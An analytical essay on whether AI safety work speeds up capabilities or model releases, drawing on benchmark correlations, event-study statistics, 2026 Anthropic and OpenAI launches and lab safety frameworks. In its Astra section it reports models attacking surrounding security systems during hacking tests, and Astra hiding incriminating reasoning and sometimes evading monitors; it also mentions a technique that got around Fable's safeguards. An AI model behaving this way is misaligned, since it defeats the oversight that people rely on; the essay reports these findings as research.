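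Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely measured capability. The ETHICS benchmark, for example, correlated with capability at least as strongly as capability benchmarks correlated with one another, which was 67.5 percent on average. But more capable models did worse on some other safety measures, because they were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

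These correlations do not show that any safety technique caused a capability gain, because the models differed in size, data and computing power, and a larger training run tends to improve many skills at once. ETHICS scores had almost the same correlation with training compute, 81.6 percent, as with capability. This suggests that a lab could improve its ETHICS score by training a bigger model. It does not show whether a technique that raises a given model's ETHICS score would also make that model better at mathematics.

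Ren and colleagues give an example that shows the difference. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, penalises both bad calibration and uncertainty about which answers are right:

Brier score = average of (accuracy - confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 - accuracy)

A lower Brier score is better. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always assigns its answers 60 percent confidence has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.24. A second model that is right 90 percent of the time but always assigns 80 percent confidence has worse calibration, yet its Brier score is 0.10 because it is much more accurate. Across the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had only a 20.1 percent correlation.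 But when researchers compare calibration methods on one model, accuracy may hardly change, and the Brier score can then be a good measure of calibration.

TruthfulQA may be a similar case. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) developed ways to read and alter how a model represents concepts such as honesty. Their methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points over the model's ordinary answers. They argue that such work does not broadly improve general capabilities, because it only nudges the behaviour of a fixed model. If they are right, a technique can greatly raise a model's score on a benchmark without making the model more capable, even when scores on that benchmark closely track capability across models.

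Later studies support the general finding of *Safetywashing* but make its exact figures look less stable. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others on the same safety topic. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models did worse. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024. But benchmarks that used a language model as the judge resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same topic did, so two scores may rise together partly because of how researchers grade the answers.

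*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared about 20 models on tests for AI agents. Models that knew more were better at completing tasks (a correlation of 60 percent) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (-44 percent). In an expanded set of 40 models, the second correlation weakened to -16 percent, a change within the margin of error. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several other benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more.

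Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in the R-Judge benchmark that could make the results of a with-and-without experiment misleading. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. A technique that only made a model more likely to call any record unsafe could therefore look like a safety improvement.

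### A checklist that covers both routes

Researchers can at least record what they expect a technique to do before anyone runs an experiment. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a 15-question form for this, the X-risk sheet ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Eight questions are about how the work could make advanced AI safer, six are about the balance between safety and capability, and the last is for other comments.

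Question 9 asks how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. Question 10 asks the authors to argue against themselves by naming a way the work could speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer. The next four ask whether the work:

- advances tasks that capability researchers already study
- helps with general goals such as reasoning, efficiency or planning
- concerns a skill that closely follows general ability in people
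- improves safety by way of improving capability.

The answers can reveal reuse that an experiment on the technique itself would miss. Hendrycks and Mazeika include a completed sheet for a paper on moral behaviour in text-based games. The researchers had modified a popular software library to make a language model generate text more efficiently, so that their experiments would finish in a reasonable time. They acknowledge that the change helps general capabilities research, although it has nothing to do with how their safety method works.

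Zou and colleagues address the two routes under separate questions in their sheet for *Representation Engineering*. Under question 9, they argue that the work does not broadly improve capabilities. Their answer to question 10 concerns risk compensation. They warn that people may become less worried about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. This could encourage companies or countries to race harder.

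A researcher who reviews many safety papers could therefore code each one separately for technique reuse and risk compensation. *Representation Engineering* would get "unlikely, according to its authors" for technique reuse and "possible" for risk compensation. The coder has to read the answers instead of relying on the question numbers, because question 10 covers both routes. In the sheet for the text-based games, the answer to question 10 was about faster software.

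The sheets record what authors expect, and authors have an interest in judging their own work favorably. Authors also cannot know how lab managers will react. Hendrycks and Mazeika discussed the worry that safety work might create a false sense of security and lead to earlier releases. In 2022 they thought many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts, and they treated a false sense of security mainly as a danger to guard against in the future.

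### From a capability effect to a faster release

Finding that a safety technique has no effect on capability nearly rules out direct reuse of that technique in that setting, provided the experiment was precise enough to detect a gain worth having and the technique didn't save money either. Indirect reuse is still possible. For example, Anthropic's work on induction heads influenced Mamba, but an experiment couldn't have compared models trained with and without it, because the work offered no training method to add or remove.

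An experiment that finds a capability gain shows only that a lab could have reused the technique. To show that the lab benefited, researchers also need evidence from citations and internal records that it adopted the technique, and evidence that the gain held at the scale of its own models. Even then, the technique may not have made the release any earlier. If Alder's sales department had already fixed the launch date, the answer checker would have improved the model without changing the date.

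The experiment is what Van Evera calls a hoop test for direct technique reuse. Suppose a good experiment would find a gain 95 percent of the time if reusing the checker sped up Alder's work, and 40 percent of the time if it did not. Finding a gain would then favour reuse by a modest likelihood ratio of about 2.4, while finding no gain would count against reuse by a ratio of 12.

The experiment cannot test for risk compensation in the same way, because it leaves out the people who decide what to release. In the experiment, Alder's misuse classifier would probably have no effect on capability or reduce it slightly, yet it led to an earlier release.

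## What does the timing of model releases show?

Release dates reflect decisions by a lab's managers. If a lab usually releases a model every three months, but releases one after two because its safety team has just finished a classifier, the early date is evidence of that decision. But it is hard to work out when the lab would have released the model without the classifier.

### How an event study works

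An event study estimates the effect of a dated event by comparing what happened afterwards with a forecast of what would have happened without it. Here the event is a safety milestone, after which a lab has better safeguards or stronger evidence of safety. The outcome is the date of the lab's next release.

Suppose Alder finishes its classifier on 1 March. Its releases have come 90 days apart on average and the last was on 10 January, so the next is forecast for 10 April. Alder releases it on 20 March, 21 days early. Over the same months, labs without a new safeguard released their models 8 days earlier than forecast, perhaps because new chips reached the whole industry. Subtracting those 8 days leaves 13 that the classifier might explain.

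One early release is weak evidence because the intervals between releases vary by chance. If the intervals between Alder's releases have a standard deviation of 20 days, about one in seven will be at least 21 days shorter than average by chance alone. Researchers would need to average over many releases.

The effect of model releases on share prices is easier to study than the timing of the releases, because share prices are available for many companies on every trading day, whereas a study of release dates gets one observation per release. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports an event study of frontier model releases in which shares in the companies most exposed to growth in AI use outperformed shares in the least exposed by 1.7 percent over five days.

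A standard formula for comparing two averages gives the number of releases needed on each side of the comparison, with and without a milestone:

releases on each side = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / change)²

Using 1.96 sets a 5 percent chance of finding a change that isn't there, and using 0.84 sets an 80 percent chance of detecting one that is. If the standard deviation is 20 days and the milestone shifts releases by 10 days, researchers need 63 releases on each side of the milestone. These inputs are illustrative, not measurements. The table keeps the standard deviation at 20 days and varies the size of the change.

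| Change to detect | Releases on each side | Time one lab would take to fill one side, at a release every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 252 | 63 years |
| 10 days | 63 | 16 years |
| 20 days | 16 | 4 years |
| 40 days | 4 | 1 year |

Three months is a realistic interval between model releases. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) used data from the research group Epoch AI on eight frontier labs and 20 benchmarks, and found that the typical lab improved its best score on a benchmark every 2.5 to 3.3 months. This is an indirect measure of how often a lab released a better model.

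Eight labs together could produce enough releases for one group in the 10-day comparison in about two years. But releases from the same lab are not independent, and labs work at different speeds, with typical intervals at the leading labs ranging from about 2.6 to 4.8 months in the same data. Subtracting the change at comparison labs, as in the Alder example, adds more noise because the estimate then depends on four averages instead of two. This doubles the requirement to 126 releases in each group, unless the subtraction also removes some of the variation that the labs share.

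Researchers also have to decide how long after the milestone to look. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell warns that people usually respond to safety improvements after a lag, so a month after a safety paper may be too soon to see a speed-up. A longer window would catch late responses, but it would also include more rival launches, chip deliveries and changes of plan, which can affect release dates too.

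Statistics are therefore unlikely to reveal shifts of a few days. Longer delays are easier to see, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model and explained why.

### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was better than almost all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company decided not to release it to the public. Instead, it gave the model to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic wrote that a wider release would require progress on safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

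Anthropic staff had already been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic chose to restrict the model even though its safety framework did not require this.

On 28 May, Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and repeated that models as capable as Mythos needed stronger cyber safeguards before general release. It expected to offer such models to all customers within weeks. The statement about safeguards is more useful than an explanation written at launch, because Anthropic named the obstacle before removing it.

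On 9 June, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone. Its classifiers flag requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, and send them to Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards, went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release".

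To launch Fable earlier, the company had set its classifiers broadly enough that they caught many harmless requests. It wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. These details suggest that unfinished safeguards were holding the launch back.

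Anthropic hurried the safeguards because it wanted to launch. A simple event study would also be misleading here, because it would treat the finished safeguards as the event and the launch as the response.

### The June interruption

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, after Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

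Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed no ability unique to its new model, since weaker models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Fable's return is weak evidence of how much danger Anthropic's managers would accept, because Anthropic had been willing to offer Fable all along and the decision that changed was the government's. It is also a poor example of the refutation test, which depends on a lab losing confidence in its own safeguard. The episode resembles a case of a better safeguard leading to a release, since the change that Anthropic described was to a classifier and a more capable model does not explain the return.

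Mythos 5, the less protected version, was the first model to come back, after the government approved it for a set of US organisations on 26 June. This order suggests that the government considered who would use a model as well as how well its safeguards worked.

### One model with two kinds of access

The launch on 9 June is the strongest evidence in the Anthropic case because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, so their capability was the same. They were released on the same day at the same price, but differed in their safeguards and in who could use them. A comparison between April and June is weaker evidence because it involves different models. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 was comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview and cost less than half as much.

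Technique reuse cannot explain that difference, because any safety research method that helped Anthropic build the underlying model would have benefited both versions equally. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic was willing to give the public this model only with the classifiers.

The contrast does not show how much time the classifiers saved. Without them, Anthropic might have waited another month or a year, or found another way to limit misuse.

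It also doesn't show whether the release offset any of the safety gain. Before 9 June, the public could use Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 still answers the requests that Fable's classifiers catch, so perfect classifiers would have left the danger in the areas they cover almost unchanged. Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

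Fable also gave the public greater capability in every area that the classifiers don't cover. More than 95 percent of early sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos 5. Some of that extra capability may be dangerous in areas other than hacking and biology. The total risk could therefore have risen even if the classifiers worked well, and the release dates don't show whether it did.

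### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI delayed training as well as release after its AI agents compromised another company's systems during a test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

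By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. Earlier models had reached only "High". OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls.

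On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was Critical but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, six days before the September release, but it had reserved that run for future versions of Astra, so the restart did not produce the released model. It does show a lab resuming work on a stronger model after meeting new safety requirements, a response that someone tracking only releases would have missed.

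An event study of Astra would also need the date OpenAI would otherwise have released it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the timing had been unclear when the company announced the slowdown. Some training stopped for two weeks, but the release could have been delayed by more or less than that.

The delay is evidence that safety concerns held back the release, but not evidence of risk compensation. Astra would probably have come out sooner if nobody at OpenAI had worried about hacking, but that doesn't show whether safety work sped up the release. The relevant comparison for that question is the case where OpenAI was just as worried but failed to improve its safeguards, and Astra would probably have come out later.

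### Safeguards that also change the model

Fable's classifiers are separate from the model, whereas some of Astra's safety improvements came from how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI credits its safeguards for the release, including stronger refusals and monitors that can stop unauthorised actions. It also describes alignment work ranging from training data to "more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning".

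Better grading could make Astra both safer and more capable by reducing reward hacking, but the experiments on reward hacking suggest that any gain depends on how faulty the earlier grading was.

OpenAI's tests do not isolate the effect of the grading. In one, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and recorded whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56 percent of the time. Astra never did, and still solved some tasks legitimately. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show whether the new grading made Astra better at solving the tasks.

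Other safety measures increased the resources needed for development. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring system needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. If better grading sped up Astra's training, monitoring and the pause may have outweighed that gain. Astra's release fits risk compensation, technique reuse or a combination of the two.

It is also unclear whether total risk rose. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past the model fell almost fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 percent. If attackers tried equally often, but Astra's greater capability made each success about five times as damaging, total damage would stay about the same. This calculation leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards, and real attacks may differ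 from those in the tests.

Some of the company's other results are also mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when researchers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

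OpenAI, like Anthropic, gave users different levels of access to the same model. Most users got Astra with strict cyber safeguards, while a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking capabilities for defence. This again suggests that safeguards shaped access. But the arrangement also had a commercial purpose, since Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

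### Delays that governments request

A government can change a model's release date without any change in the lab's own view of the risk, as happened with GPT-5.6. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

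OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that it was doing so at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given staff the same reason, according to The Information. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the public launch would follow on 9 July.

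The government's approval explains the public launch better than the preview's safeguards do. A Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail cited a report that officials had approved the launch after further testing and meetings with OpenAI. OpenAI had described the safeguards as its strongest to date, so a researcher who did not know about the request could have treated 26 June as a safety milestone and credited the safeguards with the public launch 13 days later.

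Those 13 days are longer than the 10-day shift in the sample calculation, so a single request can hide or mimic an effect of that size. Such delays may become common, because an executive order signed in June set up a voluntary arrangement in which labs could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. A comparison between labs would cancel out the delay if every lab waited the full 30 days, but not if officials took longer over models that looked more dangerous.

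Safety work could also speed up a release by reassuring officials. The testing during the GPT-5.6 preview may have helped OpenAI win approval, and Anthropic's new classifier probably helped end the export controls. But the faster release would come from lighter regulation, and it could occur even if the lab's managers had been ready to release the model all along.

### Computing power, marketing and a head start for defenders

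Some observers suspected Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company had suffered outages and capped usage at peak hours while restricting its larger, more expensive model. Lee (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that this accusation was growing louder, although Anthropic said its motive was purely safety.

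A shortage of computing power would explain the change between April and June fairly well. Fable 5 cost customers less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which suggests it was cheaper to run. Even so, Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. A cheaper model might have made a public release practical by June, even if the safeguards had already been ready in April.

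On 9 June, the public got access to Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, although the two used the same underlying model and had the same price. A company worried only about computing capacity would have had little reason to treat them differently. A shortage of computing power may help explain why the public got a model of this class in June and not in April, but it does not explain why the public got the version with more safeguards.

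Another suspicion was that the warnings were advertising. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expressed sympathy for cynics who saw Anthropic's announcements as scare-mongering, because a version of the supposedly dangerous model was on sale two months later. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the security risks credible and thought it reasonable to give trusted teams extra time.

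The marketing explanation predicts a dramatic warning followed by a release, which is what happened. It explains less well why Anthropic sent paying customers' harmless biology questions to a weaker model, or why security professionals still had to apply for versions that blocked fewer requests in October, long after the launch publicity. These facts are only modest evidence against the marketing explanation, because exclusive access can also attract customers, and Anthropic could have been both worried about hacking and pleased with the attention.

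Anthropic may also have been waiting for defenders to repair their software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyzes a lab's choice between releasing a model to everyone at once and releasing it to defenders first. When attackers and defenders both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but defenders end up about as well off as before. Their outcomes depend more on how far ahead of the attackers they are. The paper's inputs are estimates from a panel of language models, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

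If Glasswing partners fixed many serious flaws between April and June, a public release would have become less dangerous even without better classifiers. Anthropic's explanation in June emphasised the classifiers, but an event study that dated only the classifiers would also attribute to them any reduction in risk from the partners' fixes.

### Rival launches and the problem of a comparison group

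Labs release models so often that a rival's launch falls close to almost any date. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI made Grok 4.5 public in the same week as GPT-5.6. Claude Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September, two days before Astra's release, according to mythos.one's guide to Anthropic's models, *How to Use Claude Mythos*. OpenAI had already spent weeks on Astra's safeguards, so a rival's launch could not explain the whole sequence, but it might have influenced which day OpenAI chose for the release.

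*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out, and that Opus 5 overtook it on a leading index. Some commentators have speculated that US labs hold back trained models so they can respond to competitors, although no public evidence confirms this. If labs do this, a safeguard finished while a model was being held back for commercial reasons could be mistaken for the cause of its release.

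Competition also makes it difficult to use other labs as a comparison group. Their release dates are supposed to show what would have happened without the milestone, but these labs react to the lab being studied. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which a firm that credibly commits to slower development leads its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals slow only part of the way, and Gan adds that their response depends on how the commercial prize works.

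If the classifier brings Alder's launch forward by 10 days and rivals respond by launching 4 days earlier, subtracting the rivals' change would leave an apparent effect of 6 days. If the rivals instead took 4 extra days to prepare a stronger model, the apparent effect would be 14 days. Adding more labs to the comparison would not fix this error, because all of them might be reacting to Alder.

Gan's model also suggests competition could have a large effect on speed. In it, three labs progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if the labs race, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. Labs race partly for commercial leadership and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates.

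In the main version of the model, racing also makes a catastrophe much more likely than under the common rule. Removing the contest for leadership before the other cause closes more than 90 percent of that gap. The contest's share falls to 65 percent when Gan averages the results of removing the two causes in each order. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, because Gan sets the speed of the race in advance and then calculates how strongly the labs must respond to the prize to choose that speed. The model cannot show how much rivals affected Astra's release, but it illustrates how labs could move much faster without becoming less worried about danger.

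### Were labs holding back after all?

The 2024 objection to Trammell's essay was that labs showed no meaningful restraint. By the summer of 2026, that no longer applied to every lab. Anthropic kept its most capable model from the public for nine weeks, until it had a version with stronger safeguards. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training at considerable cost.

These cases fit Trammell's expectation that labs would become more restrained, but they do not show that the objection was wrong in 2024. Axios reported that Astra might be the first model that a frontier lab had committed to developing more slowly because of its cyber capabilities, which suggests that such restraint was rare before.

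The restraint was also narrow. Nine weeks is somewhat shorter than the usual gap between improvements in a lab's best benchmark scores, and both labs were worried mainly about hacking. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview while the public could not, so restricting its release may not have slowed the company's own research. In February, Anthropic had also withdrawn a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable to control, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards.

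The release of GPT-5.6 is weak evidence of restraint, because OpenAI limited it at the government's request. The August training pause is better evidence, because OpenAI gave up progress on future models as well as early sales of a finished one before any government ordered it to. Risk compensation requires a lab to have some restraint that it can relax when its safeguards improve, and a lab that makes such sacrifices has some. But we can't tell from a two-week pause how much further OpenAI would have gone if safety had been no concern.

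## Which internal records would show why a lab went ahead?

The managers who paused OpenAI's training in August presumably knew what they would have done otherwise, and some probably wrote it down. Minutes of launch meetings, drafts of risk assessments and logs of changes to training code are made around the time of a decision, and some include the reasons for it. Labs keep most of these records private.

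### The records to look for

A record helps only if it would look different had the route played no part, so the table describes both cases.

| Route | Record | If the route was at work | If it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Risk estimates before and after a safeguard | The estimate falls, then rises part of the way back as the lab plans a stronger model or wider release | The estimate falls and stays down |
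| Risk compensation | Launch options that managers rejected | Managers reject an option as too dangerous, then approve it once the safeguard works | Nobody proposed the option, or managers rejected it over cost, quality or chips |
| Risk compensation | Dated changes of plan | The launch moves forward after a safety result, and managers give the result as the reason | The date stays put, or moves before anyone knew the result |
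| Technique reuse | Training-configuration histories | The safety method enters the recipe for the faster model | The method never appears, or only in a safeguard around the finished model |
| Technique reuse | With-and-without results | The method improves performance or cuts costs for the same resources | No gain, or a loss |
| Technique reuse | Code and staff moving from safety to product teams | The training team copies the safety team's code, or a method arrives with a new colleague | The code stays where it was, and people who move work on something else |

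Suppose the minutes of a meeting at Alder on 10 February list three options: sell the new model to everyone, sell it only to vetted laboratories, or keep selling the old one. The managers reject the first because of the pathogen risk. The safety team finishes the classifier on 1 March, and on 4 March the same managers approve selling the model to everyone. Few explanations for the reversal, other than the classifier, would fit both sets of minutes. If a chip shortage had been the obstacle, Alder's purchasing records should show a delivery between the two meetings.

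The minutes would show that Alder approved the release because it had the classifier, but not whether the release offset any of the safety gain. To determine that, Alder would need four estimates of its yearly chance of contributing to a serious attack. The numbers are again invented.

| | Without the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| New model | 9 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |

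The managers need only the bottom row to decide whether the new model is safe enough to sell. A researcher also needs the top row to work out that the release cancelled a third of the safety gain. That row includes the risk if Alder had put the classifier on the old model and not released the new one. Nobody at Alder plans to do that, so they have no practical reason to estimate the risk. A lab could therefore keep honest and complete records of its launch decisions and still lack the estimate needed to detect offsetting.

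Technique reuse is easier to document. Software teams normally keep every version of a training configuration, the file that sets out the data, methods and settings for a training run. If the configuration for Alder's new model uses the answer checker to score practice answers and the previous model's does not, the training team adopted the checker between the two. A test result from just before the change would help to explain why. For example, an engineer who notes that the checker adds 2 points on coding tasks has a reason to use it that is unrelated to danger.

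Staff moves are weaker evidence because people change teams for many reasons, such as outside research crowding out the lab's own safety work.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more systematic record, in which each company logs its computing workloads, including the user, model, data and chip time, and classifies each as capabilities work or something else. They propose the log as a way to verify a slowdown, but it could also help trace reuse. An auditor might find, for example, that a dataset from Alder's safety team in March went into a capability training run in May. The log would miss ideas that engineers shared only in conversation. Dean and Larsen also warn that the basic version would not withstand a company trying to cheat, though they think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

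The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a similar plan to centralise logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Those logs would probably also contain much of the evidence on technique reuse, but someone would have to search for it.

### How a framework turns a safeguard into permission

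The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks as ruling out certain capabilities unless a lab has sufficient safeguards, which implies that the lab may go ahead once the safeguards are in place.

Anthropic built its first framework, in September 2023, on "if-then" commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it said it had hoped that requiring important safeguards for training and launching new models would push staff to develop those safeguards faster. Anthropic says this worked. It developed increasingly accurate classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, which mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons, and activated the full set of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

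This account describes a rule that could hold a model back and a safeguard that satisfied it, but does not establish that the rule delayed any particular launch. Internal project records could establish this, because they would show when the model and the safeguard were each ready. If Alder's classifier worked in January and the model finished training in March, the launch was not delayed by waiting for the classifier. But if the model was ready in January and had to wait until March for the classifier, the rule did delay the launch, and a faster safety team would have meant an earlier one.

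### Why a written threshold is not a fixed tolerance

People decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in a lab's framework, and they can also rewrite the threshold, so it doesn't reliably show how much danger the lab will accept. If that amount never changed, researchers could work out which launches a safeguard had made possible.

Anthropic found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution. Under the same policy, a less cautious company could have used the same results to justify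 not applying them.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to read the evidence optimistically. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that declaring a high threshold crossed would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause. Risk estimates made under such a policy may be too low just below a threshold, where they matter most to a study of risk compensation.

The policy's changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Some changes have little to do with how much risk the company accepts, but others alter what a safeguard has to achieve. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic released version 2.2, which no longer required the ASL-3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic said the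 dangers ASL-3 addresses would come mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from employees stealing the model.

A lab can meet a requirement by improving its protection or by narrowing the requirement, and outsiders see a compliant launch either way. A launch that depended on a narrower requirement would not be risk compensation, because there would be no safety gain to offset. Emails and drafts showing who proposed the narrower requirement, and whether a launch was waiting for it, would help to distinguish the two cases.

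### When the tolerance depends on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI both address competitors' behavior in their frameworks. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's position changed. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed weaker safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Under version 3.0, Anthropic now promises less on its own and will do more if it has a clear lead or if its competitors do more.

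OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risk has changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

| Framework | Starting point | How rivals can change it | Record this should leave |
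|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second version (2024–25) | No training or release without the required safeguards | Weaker safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | A case to the US government for regulation |
| Anthropic, from version 3.0 (February 2026) | Keep current protections and publish risk assessments | Stronger safeguards, with delays if necessary, if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all close rivals can show strong safety measures | A written comparison with rivals, which the board must approve if it plays a major role in going ahead |
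| OpenAI, from April 2025 | Sufficient safeguards before release | Adjusted requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | A public acknowledgement |

If a lab adjusts its risk limit in response to competitors, it is harder to infer that a safeguard sped up a launch. Suppose Alder will accept a risk of up to 3 in 1,000, and its new model poses a risk of 9 in 1,000 without the classifier and 2 in 1,000 with it. Alder can release the model only with the classifier. Now suppose a rival releases an unprotected model, and Alder's managers decide they could accept 10 in 1,000 because attackers can already get help elsewhere. Alder adds the classifier anyway and launches. Outsiders see a classifier followed by a launch in both cases, but in the second case Alder could have launched without it.

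With a fixed limit, the probability of a launch soon after the classifier might be 0.8 if the classifier made the launch possible and 0.2 if it did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If a rival has just released an unprotected model, the 0.2 might rise to 0.6, which would lower the ratio to about 1.3. To recover the stronger inference, a researcher would need a dated record of the limit Alder's managers were using on the day they decided.

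Under Anthropic's current policy, rivals' safety work can also slow the company down. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic promises to delay development and release until it can do the same.

### What Anthropic's Risk Reports disclose

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The first, *Risk Report* (February 2026), rates four dangers. Williams and Freund note that no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

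| Danger | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The ratings describe the risk that remains with Anthropic's safeguards in place, as the policy requires. The policy does not require an estimate of the same model's risk without a particular safeguard, or a list of launches that managers rejected. Ratings such as "low" are also too coarse to show that a risk fell by three-quarters and then doubled.

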